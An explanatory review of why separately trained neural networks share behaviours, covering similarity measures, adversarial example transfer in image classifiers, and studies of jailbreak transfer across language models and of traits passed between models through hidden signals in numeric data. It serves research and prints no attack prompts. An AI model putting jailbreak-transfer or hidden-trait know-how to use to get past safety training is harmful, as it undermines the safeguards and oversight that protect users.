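# Behaviours that recur across neural networks, and what they show about common structure

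## What it means for two neural networks to behave alike

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Networks built by different groups, with different designs and data, often go wrong in the same ways. An adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly so that one network gets it wrong, often causes errors in other networks too. Many image classifiers show a texture bias, a tendency to classify objects by surface pattern rather than shape. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its safety training should make it refuse, sometimes works on several companies' models.

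A behaviour that turns up in many separately trained networks is a shared regularity. The cause of such regularities is not obvious. Learning from the same world may push any network towards the same solution, or the developers may simply have used the same web pages as training data. The cause matters because it affects whether a safeguard built for one network will work on another.

### Networks, layers and training

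A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Its representation is the way those activations arrange inputs relative to one another, with two huskies close together and a lorry far off. Training usually starts from random weights, which a procedure called the optimiser adjusts bit by bit to reduce the network's errors. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements, such as the starting weights.

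A convolutional network, long the usual design for images, slides the same small filters across the whole picture. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words, and each layer updates the activations of every piece using information from other pieces. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, and they are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text over an enormous body of writing. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant, which includes refusing harmful requests.

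### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that two networks show the same behaviour, such as both being right 80% of the time or both being vulnerable to jailbreaks. A stronger claim is that they make the same mistakes on the same inputs. The strongest is that they produce their answers through the same internal mechanism.

Two networks can fail equally often but on different inputs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models of one billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different mixtures of text, three times per mixture with different seeds. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models, and sampled 20 answers from each to 3,212 jailbreak prompts. How often jailbreaks succeeded depended heavily on the text mixture,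 which accounted for 49% of the variation between models (though with a wide interval, 12% to 70%). Which prompts succeeded depended mostly on the individual pretraining run. From the pattern of successful prompts alone, Chang and colleagues could match a model to its pretraining run in 75 out of 75 cases, but to its text mixture in only 24 out of 50.

Inferring a shared mechanism from shared mistakes is harder still. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) treats shared mistakes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. It gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that work differently but always return the same list.

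In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of ones and zeros and keep track of whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of a few chosen units with those from a different string and checked whether the network's answer changed to match that string. In ten networks, replacing two units changed the answer to match at least 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units and one needed four. This difference is modest and hardly proves that the networks work on different principles, but it was not visible in their accuracy scores. The researchers also constructed two networks, one with internal loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical probabilities at the moment of response. No number of trials can distinguish the two from their inputs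 and outputs at that moment, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) uses algebra to reach a similar conclusion for simplified networks in which every layer is linear. Networks that compute exactly the same function can have representations that differ in their sensitivity to noise and in how easily a simple classifier can read information from them. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, may therefore work on one network but fail on another whose outputs are identical.

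### Measures of likeness

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) sorts measures into functional ones, which compare outputs, and representational ones, which compare activations.

The simplest functional measure is the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, but this flatters accurate classifiers. Take two that are each 80% accurate and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of inputs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree 68% of the time by luck. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, takes the luck out:

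kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two classifiers actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Independent classifiers would produce a kappa of 0, and a kappa of 1 means that both err on exactly the same inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that, when accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.5 is what would result if the second classifier copied half of its answers from the first and produced the rest independently.

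That reading of kappa fails when the networks have unequal accuracies. A classifier that is 95% accurate and one that is 60% accurate must disagree on at least 35% of inputs, so their kappa can't exceed about 0.15, however similar they are otherwise. Kappa is also noisy, and Klein and colleagues found that its 95% interval can span 0.2 even with 400 test images. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that kappa also ignores what the wrong answers were. If one network calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry, kappa counts that as agreement. Their variant compares the answers themselves, along with the probability each model gave them.

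Attack transfer occurs when an input made to fool one model also fools another. The attack transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the first model that also succeed on the second. If 40 altered images fool the first and 30 of those fool the second, the rate is 75%. This rate should be compared with a baseline, because very little has transferred if the second model also gets 70% of the other altered images wrong. The same prompt can succeed against a language model on one try and fail on the next, so Chang and colleagues counted a prompt as reliably successful if the model did not refuse in at least 90% of tries. By that standard, 75.0% of the prompts that succeeded against one model also succeeded against a second copy of it trained with the safety examples in a different order. The rate was 60.9% for a model from a new pretraining run on the same text and 58.7% for one pretrained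 on different text.

A detector is any classifier, such as a probe, that flags a kind of input, output or internal state. Most detectors give a score, and the usual measure of how good the scores are is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three jailbreaks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The jailbreak scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a practical failure. If every score halves when the detector moves to a new model, AUROC stays at 0.83, but an alarm set to go off at 0.5 no longer flags any of the jailbreaks. Outside detection, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*,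 use AUROC to measure how well the strength of a jailbreak on one model predicts its success on another.

A common way to compare representations is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used to argue that networks are converging. It is the share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks' representations, averaged over all inputs. A toy version with five photographs placed along a line and *k* = 1 is enough to show the calculation, although real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

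| Photograph | Position in network A | Position in network B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | husky | husky |
| husky | 2 | 1 | wolf | cat |
| wolf | 3 | 2.5 | husky | husky |
| car | 10 | 10 | lorry | lorry |
| lorry | 11 | 11 | car | car |

The nearest neighbours match for four photographs out of five, so the overlap is 0.8. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated representations of *n* inputs would overlap by *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here. If we count two nearest neighbours instead of one, the overlap rises to 1.0 (against 0.5 by chance), because both networks put the animals together and their disagreement over the husky no longer affects the score. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise the same problem with small test sets, where two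 models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. The formula also varies between papers. Angell and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbour links by the number that appear in either network, which would turn the 0.8 into 0.67.

### Five sources of likeness

Two networks can behave alike because they had the same training data, learned the same task, have common ancestry, or have designs and optimisers that share an inductive bias (a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well). They can also appear alike only because of how their similarity is measured.

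The first explanation to rule out is that the similarity is an artefact of the measurement. Gröger and colleagues found that several popular measures give higher scores to wider networks, those with more activations per layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the best score will be fairly high even if every match is accidental. Researchers can check for these effects by shuffling which input in one network is paired with which in the other, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer pair. Only the part of the original score above the shuffled results is evidence of similarity. Shuffling cannot catch every artefact, though. *Quantifying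 task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.23 between image networks on one dataset, about the same as the 0.22 between two monkeys, and attributed the much higher values in earlier work to biases in how the networks' final decisions were read out.

Two networks have common ancestry if they share starting weights or a trained base model, or if one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). To test its effect, one compares networks that have common ancestry with networks that don't, keeping everything else fixed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two post-trained copies of one pretrained model had success rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts, after a correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same text and 0.779 for runs on different text. They then repeated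 one pretraining run twice with the same seed, which kept the starting weights and data order the same. Models built on the two repeats correlated with those built on the original at only 0.839 and 0.842. Sharing the starting weights alone had no detectable effect. At this size, then, networks with common ancestry behave alike because they share a trained model, and its random starting weights hardly matter.

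The random seed leaves a mark on a model's weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes four small language models, trained from two seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed had visibly related weights, while models that shared only a dataset did not. When the weights are secret, researchers can instead test whether a trait passes from one model to another through training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prompted a model to favour owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to more than 60%. This worked only when the two models had the same or closely matched base models, so a trait that passes this way suggests that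 the models are related. Failure to pass is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models it depends on the settings of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and disappears when training adjusts all the weights.

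Researchers can isolate the effect of design by comparing networks before any training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that untrained image networks of one design with different random weights have a mean neighbour overlap of 0.83, against roughly 0.54 across designs. But a trained network and its untrained counterpart have a mean overlap of only 0.19, so training removes most of the initial arrangement. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), using a different measure, found high similarity between language models with no common ancestry, but a much lower average of 0.46 between untrained versions. Design is therefore unlikely to fully explain the similarity, and similar representations do not prove common ancestry. Comparing untrained networks cannot show the effect of the optimiser, which is the other half of the inductive bias. Testing that requires training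 one design on the same data with different optimisers.

Data and task are the hardest pair to separate. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 image models and mostly compared those with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They counted the images that only one model of a pair got right. The count was lowest when the models differed only in their starting weights, and it grew with changes to the training settings, the design, the training objective and finally the dataset. This suggests data and task matter more than design, but it doesn't separate their effects, because the most divergent pairs tended to differ in both objective and dataset. A clean test would train models with two objectives on each of two datasets. The objective certainly has some influence, since *Objective drives the consistency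 of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found it crucial to whether two models that look similar on one set of images still look similar on another.

I doubt that the small effect of data in Chang and colleagues' results (0.811 against 0.779) contradicts this ranking. Their mixtures were all variations on general text, and every model had the same safety training, so data could make less difference than it does in a switch from labelled photographs to captions from the web.

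*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable for the largest models. It uses "independently trained" for models whose designs, objectives and data selection differ but whose sources may overlap. Comparing image models with text models reduces the direct overlap, though a photograph and its caption may still come from the same web page.

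## Adversarial examples that fool many image classifiers

Researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere discovered adversarial examples for deep image classifiers in 2013, and found that many of them transferred to separately trained networks. The finding started a long debate about why such inputs exist and another about why they transfer, though the two questions are often conflated.

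### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from the common assumption that a good classifier gives nearly identical pictures the same label. They chose a picture *x* and a wrong label, then looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that makes the network give *x* + *r* that label, while keeping every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 (black) and 1 (white). No exact method exists for deep networks, so they approximated the smallest perturbation by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the network's error.

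"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding small changes that made every network tested misclassify every picture tried. AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, labelled a row of unrelated pictures as ostriches after changes of about 0.0065 per pixel. Random noise is far less harmful. One network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it classified none correctly under perturbations about a sixteenth as large that were made for that network.

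To test whether this was an accident of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues tried the altered images on other networks. They split the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, into two halves. Networks A and B had different numbers of units and learned from the first half. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the second half. The perturbations below all have a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, somewhat more than the minimum needed.

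| Perturbations made for | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B (first half, other design) | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C (second half, A's design) | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Every altered image fools the network it was made for, so the other entries in the first three rows are attack transfer rates. Changing the network's design reduced transfer very little, but training on the other half of the images cut it by more than half in most cases, even though both halves came from the same collection of digits. Transfer also depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. At the minimum size, about 0.06, only 5% to 8% of attacks transferred between networks trained on different halves, compared with about 2% for noise.

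In another experiment, one simple classifier misclassified 21.1% of the images altered to fool a different network. It also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so its errors on the altered ones are not evidence of transfer.

### How much two networks share

Transfer matters in practice because an attacker doesn't need access to the target's parameters. They can train their own classifier, make adversarial examples that fool it, and send those to the target. Averaging several networks doesn't protect them much. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) combined twelve MNIST networks trained from different seeds. The combination misclassified 87.9% of adversarial images made to fool just one of the networks, compared with 91.1% of those made to fool all twelve.

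A transfer rate measures how often one particular attack carries over, but not how many different attacks would. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the latter by looking for perpendicular attack directions. If the network behaves roughly linearly near the image, and an attack needs at least a share *a* of the effect of the single best direction, then at most 1/*a*² perpendicular directions of the same length can work. For example, if an attack needs at least a fifth of the best effect, the limit is 1/0.2² = 25 directions.

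"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" compared two fully connected MNIST networks (ones in which every unit receives every output of the layer before) and found about 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the first, of which about 25 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so the directions enclose a whole region of misclassified inputs. For two convolutional networks, the counts were only about 15 and 2. The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions therefore applies only to one pair of networks and one perturbation size. That size was fairly generous, about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly, and a larger perturbation makes room for more directions.

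Tramèr and colleagues also measured where classifiers' decision boundaries lie, meaning the borders in the space of possible images where a classifier's answer changes. They compared a neural network and two simpler models, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. In most cases, two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. The logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary. A perturbation that goes a little beyond one model's boundary will therefore usually cross another's too.

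Adversarial examples don't always transfer between two classifiers, even when both are accurate and easily fooled. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks fail to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. Explaining why classifiers have adversarial examples is therefore not enough to explain why those examples transfer.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered finely through the space of images, like fractions among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this left unexplained why an example that fools one network often fools another, since there would be no reason for two networks to have pockets in the same places. They proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

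Take a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, choosing one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With weights *w*, input *x* and perturbation *η*, the total becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most *e*. The biggest increase comes from raising every input that has a positive weight by *e* and lowering every input that has a negative weight by *e*, which is the perturbation *e*·sign(*w*). Each input then contributes *e* times the size of its weight, whatever the sign, and

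shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and *e* is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The aligned shift is then 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change each pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect. The gap widens with the size of the image, because the aligned effect grows with the number of inputs and the random one only with its square root.

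The same calculation shows why an attack could transfer between classifiers that differ a lot. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first classifier's for only 60% of the inputs. The perturbation pushes the output in the intended direction on 60% of inputs and in the opposite direction on 40%, which leaves a shift of 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.19. That is still eleven times the typical effect of noise.

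Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear, though the network as a whole is not. For example, the widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers favour such parts because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the formula should therefore work on deep networks too, with the gradient in place of the weights. This single step became known as the fast gradient sign method. With *e* = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

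To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues also hypothesised that networks trained in the usual way all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. (A later section covers this tendency to learn simple patterns.) They made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, the match with the deep network was 54.3%. This is decent evidence that near-linear behaviour accounts for a good part of transfer. However, 54.3% is still well above the 11% expected if the nine wrong digits were equally likely, and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis left some shared mistakes unexplained.

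*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raised a more serious problem for the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bends at the borders between them. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper computed exactly where a straight line from the image crosses these borders. It found that the two images lay in different regions, and that the line towards the adversarial example crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also note that attacks which recompute the gradient over many small steps work better than the single-step method, whereas on a truly linear function the extra steps would gain nothing.

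These results rule out the derivation as a literal description of a deep network. They weaken its main point less, because many small changes can still add up across a curved function, as long as it rises overall. The linear account does not explain why training should produce those weights.

### Faint patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the reason in the training images. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. The weighted sum above would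 be a non-robust feature if it were usually about 0.3 on the correct side of zero, since an attacker can move it by 0.96.

Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network may learn helpful patterns whether or not people can see them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label, and that an attack works by changing these patterns to match a different label.

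Their main experiment tests this. They perturbed each training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still plainly showed a dog to any person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that what a person can see in the picture consistently leads to the wrong answer.

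| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned only the visible objects in the fixed version would score lower, because it would label every dog a cat. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for normal pictures.

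Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network that already resisted attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly resistant network, even when its design differed from the first network's. Vulnerability thus depends at least partly on the data.

If different networks pick up the same faint patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool them all. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to perturb images of each class towards a fixed wrong class. They then trained five network designs on these images, labelled with the wrong classes. The designs that reached higher accuracy on normal pictures were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled by more of the ResNet-50's attacks. Five designs is a small sample, but the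 result matched a quite specific prediction.

The random-label result should be discounted somewhat. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint robust cues for the target class leak into the perturbed images and can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed-wrong-class version is less affected by this problem because its robust cues point mostly to the original object, and so to the wrong answer.

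Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He trained ten extra networks and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network but none of these ten. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, attacks made by the usual method caused a new network to predict the intended wrong class 52.1% of the time. His did so 0.8% of the time, though they fooled the target almost as often (98.6% against 99.6%). He then repeated the wrong-label experiment. A network trained on the usual perturbed images scored 23.7% on normal pictures, and one trained on his scored 2.5%. The second network had learned to give the visible objects their wrong labels, which it did 75.9% of the time.

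Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns, in which a network had to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones. A perfectly robust classifier exists for this task. But when 10% of the labels were wrong and a network was trained enough to fit those mistakes, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction for almost every test image.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such "bugs" exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing were exactly the ones that failed to transfer. This seems right, and it is the most useful result of the exchange for understanding transfer. A network has some quirks of its own and some sensitivities it shares with other networks, and the usual attacks exploit both.

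*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that perturbations from different networks share features that people can see. A perturbation from a single network looks like noise. When the researchers averaged the perturbations that several networks gave for the same image, much of the noise cancelled out and recognisable shapes appeared, including a frog in one case. "Non-robust" features may therefore sometimes be meaningful to people.

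Networks have less in common when they learn by different methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took non-robust features obtained under one learning method and tested them on networks trained with others. The features lost most of their usefulness, and adversarial examples made under one method hardly transferred to networks trained under another. This should not happen if these faint patterns were simply there in the images for any network to find. The training objective seems to influence which of them a network uses.

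### Crowded representations

A third account attributes adversarial examples to how networks store information. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each property of an input, such as "has fur", as a direction in its activations, and they also call these properties features. A layer with 100 units can have only 100 directions at right angles to each other. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap. This works because most features are absent from any one input, so they seldom disrupt each other. However, the overlap causes some interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others.

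A small made-up example shows how an attacker can use this. A classifier receives evidence for four classes and should pick the class with the most evidence, but it has only two internal numbers. It stores cat as "right", ship as "left", dog as "up" and lorry as "down", so the first number is the evidence for cat minus the evidence for ship, and the second is the evidence for dog minus the evidence for lorry.

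| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Lorry | Cat minus ship | Dog minus lorry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | cat |
| After the attack | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.58 | dog |

The answer is now wrong, even though no piece of evidence moved by more than 0.04 and cat still has the most. Half of the change that caused the error came from the evidence for ship and lorry, which is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs. A classifier with four internal numbers, one per class, would still have answered correctly. The attack also has no effect on a second classifier that pairs cat with lorry and dog with ship, because its two numbers are still 0.86 − 0.26 = 0.60 and 0.84 − 0.34 = 0.50. This second classifier is as vulnerable as the first, but to different perturbations.

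The link between superposition and adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks, but was cautious about whether this mattered in real ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether each affects the other, using small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Making features rarer led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability generally rose. Training the networks on adversarial examples made them store fewer. However, vulnerability dropped where features settled into opposite pairs, as they do in the table above, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

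In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether attack-resistant versions have less superposition, not whether reducing superposition makes the network resist attacks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time, and these were more accurate on the attack-resistant versions. That suggests they have less superposition, but the autoencoders' accuracy is an indirect measure of it.

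Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025, turned the idea into a prediction about transfer. Their main task resembles the cat-and-dog example: a linear network has to name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input through too few dimensions. For such a network one can calculate the best attack. If *W* is the matrix that does the squeezing, and *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the directions that the network uses to read out the true class and the wrong class, the best perturbation is proportional to

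Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attack changes each input in proportion to how far that input's stored direction points from the true class towards the wrong one. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

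Stevinson and colleagues then varied how the features occurred together in the training data and measured how often attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random seed. With independent features, each network arranged the features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Coupling the features in pairs raised this to 33%. When the features followed a pattern that tied all the classes into a single cycle, nearly every network had the same arrangement up to a rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotation doesn't affect transfer because it leaves the angles between feature directions, and hence the best attack, unchanged. In this account, the data cause transfer by restricting how networks can arrange the features they store.

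The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They tested whether overlaps between class directions in the output layer predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the two involved. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, so these overlaps cannot be the only cause. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without any narrow layer, because it led the network to use only about six dimensions.

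The overlap patterns were similar from seed to seed, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The explanation of transfer requires this similarity, though the 98% figure comes from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

### Classes that fill the space of images

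In a March 2026 paper, Salvatore and colleagues ask how many images a network would confidently call a cat. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions this set has, in the sense that a sheet of paper has two dimensions even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space.

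To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It takes the variances *λ* of the samples along perpendicular axes and computes

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

By this measure, three equal variances give a dimension of 3, variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2, and very unequal variances give a number close to 1. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the sets had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had about 10. For a standard ImageNet network, the sets had over 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, while real photographs of one class had about 20. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures to captions, gave a similar result, and the dimension was as high for a caption of random letters as for "a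 photo of a bedroom".

A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to every image. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6 on average, so each dimension the set lacks adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal sets, the squared distance is about 500 when the set has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. If the "dog" set comes that close to every picture of a cat, a small perturbation will move any of those pictures into the set.

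If this account is right, networks that resist attacks better should have sets of lower dimension, lying further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, using robust accuracies from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after every attack in a standard set, here with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. As predicted, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the sets with the fewest dimensions lay furthest from random images, at a squared distance of about 600. Even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions. Samples from nearly all of the sets looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks looked like real animals, and these came from classes whose sets had unusually few dimensions, such as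 deer, whose set had 80 dimensions in one network.

The two predictions are less independent than they appear. Sampling begins with noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If the network becomes confident after a very small change, the samples are still mostly noise and vary in nearly all of those dimensions. A figure of 3,060 may therefore partly reflect how small a change is enough. The correlation also can't show that a lower dimension causes robustness, since training against attacks could produce both. The simplified model gives a reason to expect a causal link, but only for ellipsoids.

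The account explains why some wrong answer lies close to every image, but not why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks could both classify huge sets of images as "dog" and still require quite different perturbations to reach those sets.

### Data against design

The accounts differ on when an attack on one network should transfer to another. The linear account predicts transfer if the two networks have learned similar weights, and the non-robust-feature account predicts it if they rely on the same faint patterns. Superposition by itself predicts only vulnerability, but it also predicts transfer if the data push the networks into similar arrangements. High-dimensional class sets predict vulnerability alone. The three accounts that can explain transfer all suggest that it should be more common between networks trained on the same data than between those trained on different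 data.

A result from computer security fits this expectation. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (WorldS4, 2026) attacked systems that classify network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They trained two kinds of classifier, Random Forest and XGBoost, on each of two public datasets, then tested how well attacks transferred between every pair of the four resulting models. 89–100% of attacks transferred between models trained on the same dataset, compared with 5–44% between models trained on different datasets, even though all comparisons across datasets used ten measurements common to both.

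This comparison may overstate the importance of data relative to design, because the data changed much more than the design did. Random Forest and XGBoost, which are not neural networks, both combine many decision trees, whereas an analysis of the ten shared measurements found that the two datasets occupied clearly separate regions. The MNIST experiment of 2013 is a fairer test in one respect, because both halves of its training data came from the same source. The training images still mattered more than the number of units, but the networks were all fully connected and differed little. Larger differences in design do matter, as the radial basis function network shows, and so does the learning method.

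All three accounts predict the drop across datasets, so these results don't distinguish between them. A more informative experiment would change which features occur together in the training images while leaving each feature as predictive of the label as before. If superposition is responsible, transfer should change, as it did in the artificial task, but if networks merely share a list of faint patterns, transfer should stay about the same.

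### Robustness in 2026

The main defence is still adversarial training, which adds newly generated adversarial examples to the training images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version on MNIST and cut a network's error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks generated on the undefended network caused slightly more errors in the defended one, 19.6%, than attacks generated on the defended network itself. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such results occur because some defences barely move the decision boundary and only spoil the gradient that an attacker would use to find it. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient on another network. They found that adversarial training increased the average gap between two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, which was too little to stop attacks from transferring.

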